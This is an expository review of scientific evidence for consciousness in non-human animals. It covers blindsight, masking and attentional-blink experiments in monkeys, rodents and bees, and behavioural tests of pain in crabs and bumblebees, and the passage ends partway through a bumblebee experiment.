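# Evidence for Consciousness in Non-Human Animals, and What Missing Evidence Shows

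## The question and how consciousness is studied in humans

Research on animal consciousness asks which animals have experiences, and what would count as evidence that they do. Workers in some crab fisheries twist the claws off live crabs, keep the claws and throw the animals back into the sea. McCambridge, Dick and Elwood (2016), in *Effects of Autotomy Compared to Manual Declawing on Contests between Males*, compared male brown crabs that had lost a claw this way with males that had shed one themselves, which crabs can do at a joint near the body. The researchers thought some of the declawed males' behaviour suggested "an awareness of the wound". Declawed crabs tend and shield the injury, and some shudder, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, a 2025 review. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing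 Attitudes*, describes an experiment in which shore crabs received an injection of formalin, an irritant, into one claw. They rubbed the claw, held it against the shell and used it less for walking. A fifth of them shed the claw, while no control animal did.

Such a crab's nervous system clearly registers the damage, but that is only nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. Nociception can produce a quick reflex withdrawal, but guarding a wound seems to involve something more. The 2025 review concludes with high confidence that declawing causes suffering. Elwood, who ran many of the pain experiments on crustaceans, considers pain a real possibility in these animals but says that no experiment can prove it. Both accept the observations of what the crabs did, and the open question is how far such behaviour supports a conclusion about feeling.

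### What "consciousness" means here

The word "conscious" has several senses, and a crab is conscious in some of them. People call a creature conscious when it is awake, or when it perceives its surroundings and responds to them. Hardly anyone disputes that many kinds of animals are conscious in both of these senses.

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block introduced a more demanding sense of consciousness, called access consciousness. A mental representation is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action. A driver who sees a red light and can use that fact to brake or plan another route has access consciousness of the light. Speech is good evidence of access in humans, but the definition does not require it.

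Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. This report is about phenomenal consciousness, and "consciousness" refers to it from here on. Many scientists say "sentience" instead, often with the narrower meaning of a capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

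Self-consciousness is different again, and it comes in grades. In the lowest grade, an animal keeps track of which changes in its senses its own movements have caused, and in the highest, a person thinks of herself as a character in a life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* treats the low grades as probably very widespread among animals and the highest as possibly unique to humans. A crab could be in pain without any of the higher grades, so a failure to recognise itself or think about its own future would not show whether its wound hurts.

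These concepts are distinct, but evidence for one can still be evidence for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but a fever is still a sign of influenza. Similarly, an animal's ability to reason flexibly about what it perceives might be good evidence that it has experiences, if the two are connected in the right way. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether they are connected, and how closely.

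### Other minds

Philosophers call the question of which animals are conscious the distribution question. What those animals' experiences are like is a further, harder question. Nagel assumed that there is something it is like to be a bat, and argued that science could not find out what. The privacy of experience is not enough to rule out an answer to the distribution question, though some people say it makes both questions unanswerable. One would also have to assume that consciousness explains no behaviour apart from speech. If it helps to explain anything else an animal does, then the animal's behaviour is evidence of whether it is conscious.

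Nobody observes another person's experience directly either. In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025), a dialogue between a believer, a sceptic and a moderate, the moderate defends the ordinary belief in other people's minds as an inference to the best explanation. People talk constantly about how they feel, and what they say fits their faces and actions. They could all be faking, or using the same words for internal computations that feel like nothing. But the moderate argues that both hypotheses require a vast difference between oneself and everyone else, with no evidence for it and no account of how it arose. The hypothesis that other people have similar experiences explains all the same evidence without assuming such a difference.

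Doubt about whether other humans are conscious is therefore confined to philosophical discussion, but doubt about fishes, octopuses and bees is not, because these animals cannot take part in the conversation that makes the human case so strong. The moderate thinks that the same inference still applies to preverbal children and dogs. Excitement is a good explanation of why a dog behaves as it does when it chases a ball, and an unfelt analogue of excitement is a contrived one. The sceptic replies that science has stricter standards than everyday life for accepting something as a cause, and that conscious states have not met them.

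### A short history

Charles Darwin wanted to show that human and animal minds are continuous, and relied heavily on anecdotes that correspondents sent him. His protégé George Romanes continued the project after Darwin's death. Conwy Lloyd Morgan distrusted the anecdotes, but he still inferred other people's minds from his own, and animals' minds from other people's. The physiologist David Ferrier, who stimulated animals' brains with electricity, was more cautious, and warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot might be "merely a reflex phenomenon". In 1913 the psychologist John Watson proposed that psychology drop mental states and study only stimuli and responses that anyone could observe. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how his movement, behaviourism, all but banned subjective experience from experimental psychology for much of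 the first half of the century. Medical research on experience continued, and in the 1930s and 1940s the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epileptic patients and asked them what they experienced.

Donald Griffin, known for proving that bats navigate by echo, reopened the question of animal consciousness in the 1970s. He called for a "cognitive ethology" that would study animal minds in natural settings, and took flexible, versatile behaviour as the main evidence of consciousness. Critics attacked the programme heavily. The present field owes at least as much to the science of human consciousness that developed from the 1990s. Researchers in that science depended on experiments with macaque monkeys, and so already assumed that other primates are conscious. Animal welfare law also encouraged interest in the question, since legislators had to decide which animals to cover,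 and groups of scientists issued public declarations on animal consciousness in 2012 and 2024. The West's long hesitation is unusual, since Hindu, Buddhist and Jain traditions, and many indigenous ones, have always treated animals as fellow subjects of experience.

### Comparing seen with unseen

Researchers who study humans have an advantage that Griffin lacked, because their subjects can say what they experienced. In the standard design, an experimenter shows the same stimulus many times under conditions so poor that people notice it only some of the time. After each showing, participants report whether they saw it. The experimenter then compares the seen and unseen trials for differences in what the person can do and in what the brain does. Researchers who use this comparison to study the brain are looking for neural correlates of consciousness, which are brain activity that accompanies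 conscious experience and is absent when the same processing happens unconsciously.

Masking is one of the most common ways to produce the unseen trials. The experimenter flashes a target and follows it with a second image, the mask, in the same part of the screen. People fail to perceive the target unless the gap between the two exceeds about 50 milliseconds (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007, *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*). Yet the hidden target still affects how they respond. In a much-repeated experiment, people judge whether a number is larger or smaller than five, just after being shown a heavily masked number that they cannot detect. They answer faster and more accurately when both numbers fall on the same side of five, according to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, so their brains have processed the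 hidden number as a quantity.

Varying the gap makes seen and unseen trials differ on the screen as well as in the mind. Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, avoided this by changing only the target's position between trials. They flashed a short tilted line at one of eight places around the centre of a screen, then showed a mask whose contrast they had tuned to each participant so that the line would be visible about half the time. Participants pressed a key for the line's position, guessing if necessary, then judged whether that answer was right and reported whether they had seen the line. They were told to answer "unseen" only if they had no perception of its position at all. They picked the right place on 86.6 per cent of seen trials and 50.7 per cent of unseen trials, compared with the 12.5 per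 cent expected from pure guessing.

The researchers had many trials with the same display and the same correct response that differed only in whether participants reported seeing the line. They recorded electrical and magnetic signals from the head and trained a computer program to work out the line's position from them. For roughly the first 270 milliseconds, the program did equally well on seen and unseen trials. After that, the recordings from seen trials carried somewhat more information about position, and the extra information came from regions near the top of the parietal and frontal lobes. The difference was small, and the sample was twelve people. The program gave the true position an average probability of 0.162 on seen trials and 0.155 on unseen ones, with chance at 0.125. Even when participants reported seeing nothing and picked the wrong place, a trace of the right place remained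 in their brain signals for up to 800 milliseconds.

A difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials may not be the experience itself. The participant may have been paying closer attention on the seen trials before the stimulus appeared, or the extra activity may come from preparing an answer. Some experimenters therefore infer what people saw from involuntary eye movements instead of relying on reports, but they still need reports at some stage to validate the inference. This becomes a problem if animals are to be judged by the same standard. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human skull and found the basic dispute unresolved. After some thirty years of such work, researchers do not agree even on whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, at the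 front of the brain.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, can abolish sight across a whole region of the visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues on DB, a patient with this kind of damage. They flashed a light in the region where DB said he saw nothing and asked him to guess where it was. His guesses matched the light's position weakly when he made them by moving his eyes, but very clearly when he reached out with a finger, especially for larger targets. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at rates well above chance.

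Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. He also added a simple control he called commentary keys. After each forced guess, the patient pressed a key to indicate whether he had consciously seen the stimulus or was responding on some other basis. This separated the patient's judgement about the stimulus from his report of his own experience. Patients with blindsight could judge the stimulus correctly while reporting that they had not seen it.

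The most vivid case came later. Two strokes had destroyed the visual cortex of a patient, TN, first on one side and then on the other, leaving him clinically blind across his entire visual field. De Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, filmed him walking the length of a long corridor and skilfully steering around obstacles they had placed in it. Anyone who saw only the film would think he could see.

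Weiskrantz himself concluded from blindsight that, since people can respond aptly to things they do not consciously see, an animal's apt response to a visual stimulus does not by itself show that the animal consciously sees it. The sceptic in Birch's dialogue extends this argument to complex behaviour generally. The argument removes one piece of support for animal consciousness but is not evidence against it. Birch's moderate replies that blindsight is a rare abnormality and gives no reason to think that unconscious mechanisms run most of human life. This is a fair point, but in healthy people, masking produces a milder version of the same split between responding and consciously seeing, so the sceptic's case does not depend on a few stroke patients.

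A more serious challenge comes from researchers who think that blindsight patients have faint, degraded conscious vision but are too cautious to call it seeing, particularly when they can only answer yes or no. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual findings in a patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's successes came from conscious but severely degraded vision. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness*, a 2025 study of eight people with cortical blindness, all eight reported at least an occasional experience in the blind field, though four did so on fewer than a tenth of trials. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, extend the point to masking, where several effects seem to disappear once participants can answer on a graded scale. They do not deny that unconscious perception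 exists, but they think earlier studies overestimated its extent. On the other side, LeDoux and colleagues point to tests in which blindsight differs from ordinary weak vision. Patients are much worse at detecting whether a stimulus is there than their success at forced choices would suggest.

Whether skilled visual behaviour in humans can occur without any experience affects how we should interpret similar behaviour in animals. If it nearly always comes with at least a dim experience, sceptics lose their best counterexample, and a crab steering around an obstacle is slightly stronger evidence of consciousness. If some people do show such skill with no experience at all, the crab's behaviour is very weak evidence. The evidence now suggests that such cases are rarer than early reports implied, but TN's walk is hard to explain only by a reluctance to report faint experiences. Skilled behaviour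 is therefore weak evidence of consciousness, and how weak depends largely on the skill.

### Markers

Researchers call an observable behaviour, ability or brain feature a marker of consciousness if finding it raises the probability that its bearer is conscious. Markers need not be infallible. People identified gold by its shine and softness long before anyone knew its atomic structure. Some of what they picked out was not gold, but the method gave them samples to study and eventually led to a theory. Many animal researchers hope to proceed in the same way, without waiting for an agreed theory of consciousness.

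Once verbal report is set aside, researchers with different theories favour different markers of consciousness. Supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to many systems, look for working memory, attention and the combining of information across the senses. Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, doubt that any such ability is relevant. Birch has proposed an approach that relies on theory as little as possible. His facilitation hypothesis is that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier to exercise on it than perceiving it unconsciously does. Researchers identify these abilities through experiments on seen and unseen stimuli in humans, and revise the list as the results change. By this test, steering around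 an obstacle would be weak evidence of consciousness in an animal, since TN could do that too. An ability that people can exercise only, or much more easily, on stimuli they report seeing would be stronger evidence.

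## Experiments that look for unconscious and conscious perception in animals

To test animals for abilities that depend on conscious perception, experimenters have to know when an animal consciously sees a stimulus and when its brain processes it unconsciously, but the animal cannot tell them. The first attempts used macaque monkeys with the same kind of brain damage as blindsight patients.

### Monkeys with blindsight

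In 1995 the neuroscientists Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported tests on macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. In one task a light always appeared in the blind half of the visual field, and the monkeys were good at touching the right place. In another task some trials had no light, and the monkeys had learned to press a large outlined square on those trials. When a light appeared in the blind half, they almost always pressed the square, classing the light as absent. Human patients who later did the same task gave similar results.

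Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found several faults in this design. The square appeared in only one of the two tasks, and monkeys with this damage nearly always look first at anything conspicuous in the healthy half of their vision, so the square itself may have attracted them. Cowey and Stoerig also ran the tasks months apart, so the monkeys may have changed strategy in between. They did not check whether very faint lights would produce the same gap in healthy vision, and they could not tell whether a monkey had failed to notice a light or was reluctant to respond to one.

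Yoshida and Isa trained two Japanese macaques, removed the left primary visual cortex of each, and tested them more than a year later. The monkeys answered with eye movements for juice. In forced-choice blocks, a target appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. Yes-no blocks used identical targets in the same session, but a target appeared on only 30 per cent of trials, and the monkey had to keep looking at the centre when there was none. With targets in the blind half of the visual field, the two monkeys chose the correct position on 94 and 92 per cent of forced-choice trials. In the yes-no blocks, they looked at the same targets only 51 and 58 per cent of the time.

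Part of that drop is expected, because monkeys can guess correctly in a forced-choice task. A monkey that scores 90 per cent with two options has probably found the target on 80 per cent of trials and guessed right on half of the rest. By this calculation, the monkeys should still have detected 88 and 85 per cent of the targets, far more than they did. When Yoshida and Isa put very faint targets in the healthy half, the monkeys located 83 and 91 per cent and detected 70 and 84 per cent, about what the same calculation predicts.

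The researchers also controlled for the monkeys' willingness to respond. They varied how often a target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to move their eyes, and used the hits and false alarms to calculate how well each monkey could tell a target from a blank regardless of that willingness. In the blind half, this sensitivity was clearly lower in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task, though still above zero. For faint targets in the healthy half, it did not differ between the tasks.

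If blindsight were ordinary dim vision, the blind half of the visual field should have behaved like the healthy half with faint targets. It did not, which counts against that explanation. But the pattern is less distinctive than it looks. Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, notes that healthy monkeys and people can also locate stimuli they fail to detect, given the right display.

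It is also unclear whether the monkeys' "no" was a report of what they saw. Yoshida and Isa compare them with the patient G.Y., whose yes or no is an introspective report, whereas the monkeys' choice between moving their eyes and keeping them still was an economic decision about juice rewards. The monkeys leaned towards "yes". G.Y. leaned towards "no" when he reported what he saw, but not when he was allowed to guess whether something was there, which is closer to the monkeys' task.

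Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, give a more general version of the sceptic's argument, that pressing a square that means "blank" could be one more learned response controlled by unconscious information. They think the blindsight work bears more directly on whether conscious vision in monkeys, if it exists, depends on the same brain regions as ours. The critics they have in mind do not argue that monkeys lack consciousness. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, for example, assumes that many animals are conscious, on grounds she describes as non-scientific, but objects to the quality of the evidence.

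One way to avoid the worry about trained answers is not to train animals to report what they see. *A new no-report paradigm* (Hesse and Tsao, 2020) used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people see the two alternate. Each picture had its own small spot that kept jumping to a new place, and the subject only had to follow the spot. People follow the spot on whichever picture they are seeing at that moment. Six people did this while also pressing buttons to show which picture they saw, and their eye movements matched the buttons 93 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then used the method on two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. Here too, the inference about what the monkeys saw rests on reports, because the method was checked against the six people's button presses.

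### Opposite effects from long and short cues

With undamaged animals, experimenters have to hide the stimulus some other way, and then find a sign that it has been processed unconsciously. In people, psychologists do this with tasks where conscious and unconscious perception push behaviour in opposite directions. In one such task, the experimenter shows "SPICE" and asks for a word beginning "SPI", but not the one just shown. People who consciously saw the word avoid it and write something like "SPIKE", while people who saw it too briefly to notice tend to write "SPICE", because it has come to mind and they do not know to avoid it.

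Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, devised versions of this that need no language. In seven experiments with 145 adult humans and four rhesus macaques, they first established the opposite effects in people and then looked for them in monkeys. Each trial began with the subject looking at the centre of a screen. A star then appeared on the left or right, always followed by a target on the other side, and the subject had to look at the target. A subject who learned this rule could use the star to predict where the target would appear.

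The star's sudden flash draws attention automatically, which slows the response because the target appears on the opposite side. A subject who has learned this rule can use the star to prepare for the target's location, which speeds up the response. The experimenters showed the star for 250 milliseconds on some trials and for only 17 or 33 milliseconds on others, and compared both with trials where the cue gave no information about the target.

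After the long star, both species found the target faster than with an uninformative cue. After the very short one, both were slower than with an equally short uninformative cue. People reported that they had not seen the short stars. The slowing is important because it means that the short star reached the visual system and affected behaviour.

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, a short companion paper, describes another task with the same logic. A reward is hidden in one of two treasure chests on a screen, and a star marks the wrong one. The 36 human participants quickly learned to pick the other chest when they could see the star. When they could not see it, they did worse than chance, because the star drew them to the empty chest. The monkeys also learned the rule with the long cue. With the short cue, they chose correctly only 43.5 per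 cent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. Guessing would produce a score that far from 50 per cent about twice in ten thousand attempts.

Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that macaques have both unconscious processing and "functional human-like visual awareness". Hampton admires the experiments but doubts that they go much beyond earlier parallels between monkeys and humans, such as blindsight. He also disputes calling the result a double dissociation, which he takes to require two manipulations with complementary effects on two different outcomes. Ben-Haim's team varied only how long the cue appeared and measured performance on one kind of task. Hampton's larger objection is that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should need consciousness when people can learn grammatical patterns and complicated motor skills without it. With a theory of what consciousness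 does for cognition, experimenters could predict which behaviours require it.

### The signal-strength objection

People notice a star that stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds but not one that stays for 17, and the longer display also sends a much stronger signal into the brain. A weak signal might be enough to attract attention but too weak to support learning, whether or not the animal experiences anything. In that case, the opposite effects would come from one unconscious system responding to signals of different strengths.

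Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, describes how this might work. Looking towards a flash is an innate response. To look in the opposite direction, the brain has to get the flash into working memory and use it to suppress the reflex, and only a sufficiently salient stimulus reaches working memory. Such stimuli also produce awareness in humans. But Gutfreund argues that a monkey could learn to look away without being aware of the flash, and that the data fit this possibility equally well.

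Ben-Haim's team replied with two further tests on people. In one, they told some participants about the hidden stars partway through the experiment. Many then reported seeing the stars and did nearly as well as participants who had the long cue. The stars were as brief as before, so a stronger signal on the screen cannot explain the improvement. In the other test, participants were told at the outset that the star predicted the target's position, so they did not have to learn this during the test. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse than chance when they did not.

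These are good controls, but the first leaves a gap. Telling people about the stars may have changed how they directed their attention, and attention strengthens the brain's response to a stimulus, so the signal in the brain may have grown even though the one on the screen did not. Newer work also supports the human half of the argument. People shown an image in one eye usually cannot say which eye it was, yet *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues*, a 2026 study, found that this information can still steer their attention. The monkey argument depends on a separate question, whether the learned counter-response needs awareness.

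The controls reach macaques only by analogy. Both relied on telling people something and then asking them what they saw. Crump and Birch point out that the team must assume that an explanation ruled out in humans is also ruled out in macaques. They find this persuasive, because macaque brains are so similar to ours, but the same similarity already makes it very likely that macaques are conscious. For a bee or an octopus, whose consciousness is really in dispute, the similarity is missing and so is the argument. (Gutfreund's other charge, that it is circular to validate an animal test by human reports, applies to far more than this experiment.)

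### The attentional blink in macaques

People can also miss a stimulus that has not become weaker. When they have to attend to one target, they often fail to notice a second one that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Psychologists call this the attentional blink.

Most attentional blink experiments use letters and digits, which do not suit monkeys. Chinen, Kawabata and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccessible time to visual awareness during attentional blinks in macaques and humans*, used simple shapes instead and gave the same task to people and two macaques. A patch of horizontal or vertical stripes appeared at the centre of the screen. On half of the trials, a white disk flashed to the left 50 to 850 milliseconds later, and two masks followed. Subjects only had to detect the disk in the single task, but also had to report the stripes' orientation in the dual task. The monkeys answered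 by releasing a bar for the disk and touching one of two other bars for the stripes.

Both species missed the disk more often in the dual task, and both showed the U-shaped curve typical of the blink. Performance was a little better when the disk followed almost immediately, fell at longer gaps, and then recovered. The deficit covered gaps of 50 to 700 milliseconds in macaques and 50 to 450 in humans. The macaque curve resembled the human one stretched in time about 1.7-fold, and both monkeys were slower than every human participant. The researchers attribute the difference to a late stage of processing that leads to awareness, partly because earlier work found that masking follows roughly the same time course in the two species.

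The signal-strength objection is weaker against this result than against the star experiment, because the display was the same in both tasks and the monkeys missed the disk only when they also had to attend to the stripes. Human brain recordings support treating the blink differently from masking. The 2025 study *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* matched masking and the blink so that they impaired performance equally on a task about an illusory triangle. Masking disrupted the processing at around 200 to 250 milliseconds that joins separate parts into a shape, while the blink left it intact. A stimulus missed because of the blink is therefore processed further than a masked one.

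The difficulty disappeared once the gap was long enough, which would not happen if the only problem were that two tasks are harder than one. But the monkeys may have registered the disk and then lost it because the stripes were still occupying some limited process, which need not involve experience. The study tested only two monkeys, so it is better evidence that macaques have an attentional blink than for any precise comparison of its length.

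### Masking in rats and mice

Rodents have been harder to test. In *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*, Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2019) trained seven rats to hold their noses at a sensor and leave it when a striped patch flashed on a screen. On some trials, a patterned surround appeared 50 milliseconds after the patch as a mask. Five people did a similar task. Training each rat took 52 to 106 days, and introducing the mask was the hardest part.

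The mask made every rat respond more often, even when there had been no patch, which did not happen with the people. After the researchers corrected for this, the mask made the patch harder to detect on average, but the effect was statistically significant in only three of the seven rats. In their earlier study, *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats*, well-trained rats that had to tell one stripe direction from another showed no masking, although the mask changed the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats. Dell and colleagues suspect that the task was close to the limit of what rats can learn, in which case we can conclude little from the results about how rats see.

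Mice did better in a simpler task. Gale, Strawder and colleagues (2023), in *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, taught 16 mice to turn a small wheel towards the side where an image had flashed. The Allen Institute, where the team worked, reports in *Delving into the science of a mystifying optical illusion* that the mice could no longer do this reliably when masks followed on both sides of the screen. Sixteen people who did the task with a keyboard performed very similarly, and their ratings of how visible the image was fell along with their accuracy. According to the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice*, the masking was strong when the gap between image and mask was 17 milliseconds, and the mice could detect the image once the gap passed 50 milliseconds. When the team switched off the primary visual cortex just as the mask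 appeared, the mask no longer stopped the mice from locating the image.

The recordings from the mice are also suggestive. Activity in the primary visual cortex indicated with almost perfect accuracy which side the image had been on, even though the mice got many masked trials wrong. On those trials, the mice did not use information that was present in their brains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* states that nobody has successfully adapted techniques for separating conscious from unconscious vision for use in rodents, whose eyes and brains specialise in detecting movement in dim light. That now looks too strong for masking, which does ruin mice's performance. But the mouse experiments do not show hidden images pushing behaviour in the opposite direction from visible ones, as Ben-Haim's team found in monkeys. A masked image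 may fail to guide a mouse's choice because the mouse did not experience it, or because the signal was too scrambled by then to guide anything.

### One threshold across many tasks

Crump and Birch propose a way to answer the signal-strength objection that does not rely on the animal having a brain like ours. It builds on Birch's facilitation hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, all the abilities that conscious perception makes easier should improve at the same point, when the animal's perception of the stimulus becomes conscious.

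The experimenter would start with one task like Ben-Haim's and vary the duration or contrast of the stimulus in small steps. If an animal's performance changed abruptly at about 50 milliseconds, that duration would be a candidate for the boundary between unconscious and conscious perception. The experimenter would then test the same animal on quite different tasks, with the same kind of stimulus, to see whether performance changes abruptly at about 50 milliseconds again.

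A stronger signal alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Different tasks need different amounts of information, so we would expect some to become possible at 30 milliseconds and others at 80 or 100, with gradual improvement in between. If many unrelated abilities all improved at the same point, the sceptic would have to call it a coincidence, which would be harder to believe with each further task. Crump and Birch think a result like this would be strong evidence even in bees, crabs or octopuses. The threshold need not match ours, as the blink results suggest that it may well differ between species.

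The proposal depends on choosing abilities that are linked to awareness in people. Crump and Birch suggest three kinds of learning, but the human evidence for that link is uneven.

Trace conditioning is learning that one event predicts another when there is a gap between them, as when a tone stops and a puff of air hits the eye a second later. Crump and Birch describe it as apparently requiring awareness, and cite experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire from the late 1990s. Everyone in those experiments could hear the tone, but the people who learned were the ones who had noticed that it predicted the puff. The experiments therefore link learning to awareness of the relationship between the tone and the puff, and do not directly show that people cannot learn from a tone they never consciously heard. Other experimenters have conditioned sleeping people to associate tones with smells,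 which casts doubt on whether trace conditioning requires either kind of awareness.

In reversal learning, an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and another does not, and then the experimenter swaps them. People adapt to the swap faster when they can see the stimuli than when the stimuli are masked, but they can manage some reversal learning without awareness. This is consistent with the facilitation hypothesis, which predicts only that awareness makes tasks easier. An experimenter would therefore look for a jump in speed, and slow reversal alone would not show that an animal perceives the stimuli unconsciously.

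The third ability is cross-modal learning, which uses information from one sense to guide behaviour in another. Crump and Birch say only that it "may need" conscious perception, and they list several studies suggesting that it doesn't. One of them reported that people learned links between sounds and images without consciously perceiving either. Newer work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of link. In *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness* (2021), people located a sound while a picture flashed for 24 milliseconds between two masks, and they rated how visible the picture was on a four-point scale. Whether the picture and the sound matched in meaning and location affected how people combined them, and this effect depended on whether people were aware of the picture. An effect of sight on hearing is therefore too crude a marker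 of conscious perception.

Bumblebees have a form of this ability. In an experiment by Cwyn Solvi, Selene Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka (2020), bees learned that one of two shapes, a cube or a sphere, came with a reward. They could see the shapes but not touch them. Later, in the dark, when they could feel the shapes but not see them, the bees spent more time on the shape that had come with the reward. They had therefore stored information about the shape in a form that both sight and touch could use.

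This is impressive for an insect, and by the facilitation hypothesis it is some evidence of consciousness. But it is not yet the kind of evidence Crump and Birch are asking for, because the bees had a good view of the shapes during training. To test the hypothesis, researchers would show the bees the shapes for shorter and shorter times and see whether recognition by touch fails abruptly, and then whether trace conditioning and reversal learning fail at the same exposure time. Without such a test, the experiment shows that bees have the ability, but not that it depends on a special kind of processing.

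Crump and Birch would also like experiments to use more demanding tasks, in which the animal must combine several features of a stimulus or information from several senses, or hold information over a delay. They base this on evidence that masked stimuli in people can trigger only a limited range of prepared responses, though some of these look quite sophisticated. For example, a masked stop signal can make a person hold back a movement. So a go or no-go response, even one learned over thousands of trials, is weaker evidence of conscious perception than a new response to an unfamiliar situation.

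Gutfreund would not be persuaded even if many tasks shared a threshold. Working memory helps with all of these tasks, so a single jump might mark when a stimulus enters working memory, with or without any experience. Crump and Birch raise a related difficulty. Visible stimuli might set off only one-way processing in an animal, while in humans they set off loops in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. One could then conclude either that consciousness does not need the loops or that the experiment had separated two kinds of unconscious processing. They think this dispute would be hard to settle but not necessarily impossible.

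The proposal would therefore show less than its best case suggests, but it would still be useful. It would answer the signal-strength objection, the most specific one against the existing experiments. It would also show that an animal's processing has a division that matches, task by task, the one people describe as the difference between seeing and not seeing. Anyone who thinks behaviour can be evidence of consciousness should then think it considerably more likely that the animal is conscious.

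The method is hard to use because, for each species, researchers would have to hide stimuli in a way that suits its senses, train it on several difficult tasks, and measure the threshold in each task. The rats needed months of training for a single task. The method also works only on animals that can learn enough different things. It might suit octopuses and bees, but snails, earthworms and sea slugs may not have a wide enough range of abilities, whether or not they have experiences.

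## Behavioural signs of pain and pleasure

Researchers have tested few animals for conscious vision, but they have studied reactions to injury in many kinds, including crabs, fish and bees. Most of the evidence for consciousness in these groups therefore concerns pain. As with the declawed crabs, it is hard to tell whether an animal that responds to damage also feels pain.

### Why a reflex is not enough

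A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull the hand away before it hurts, because nociception alone causes the withdrawal. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* that a similar reflex in an animal would not indicate pain. Octopus arms can withdraw even after being severed. In an experiment that Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, they pulled away from forceps, fresh water and acid, but not from a gentle touch.

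Some responses that look more like pain don't need a brain either. Jellyfish and sea anemones have no central nervous system, yet they can become more sensitive after a harmful stimulus, so a lasting change in behaviour is not enough to show pain. A rat's spinal cord can still learn simple associations and make simple trade-offs after it is disconnected from the brain. In mammals, the reflex and the feeling can also change separately. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, some conditions alter reported pain but not reflexes, while others do the reverse.

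Researchers look for behaviour that seems to require a brain to combine several kinds of information about harm. They have concentrated on animals that put up with harm to get something they want, tend a wound less after a painkiller, learn to avoid a place where they were hurt, or seek out pain relief.

### Trading harm against other needs

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one without another to move into. In 2009 Appel and Elwood published an experiment that measured how strong an electric shock a crab would endure before leaving its shell. They housed some crabs in a preferred species of shell and others in a less preferred one, then shocked each crab's abdomen every two seconds at rising voltage. The type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which the crabs first reacted, but crabs in preferred shells stayed until an average of 17.7 volts, while those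 in less preferred shells left at an average of 15.0.

*Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews this and later experiments. In one, the shocked crabs were in water with the smell of a predator, another smell, or no smell. When they could smell a predator, 41 per cent left their shells, compared with 80 per cent with the other smell and 95 per cent with no smell. In another, crabs that had stayed in their shells through weaker shocks were then offered an empty shell. They approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Crabs still showed changes of this kind 24 hours after the shocks.

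Elwood concludes that these results rule out a mere reflex. But a predator's smell might simply inhibit the escape reflex, as a second stimulus can inhibit reflexes in sea anemones. Crump and colleagues set their standard for trade-offs with this possibility in mind, and had only medium confidence that hermit crabs met it. The crabs' interest in new shells a day later is harder to explain this way, since there was no longer a shock or an escape reflex to inhibit.

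Bumblebees have passed a version of the test that relies on memory. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees forage one at a time at four feeders, two marked with one colour and two with another. One pair always held 40 per cent sugar solution, while the other held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. The bees foraged first with every feeder at room temperature, and then with the pair that always held 40 per cent heated to 55 °C.

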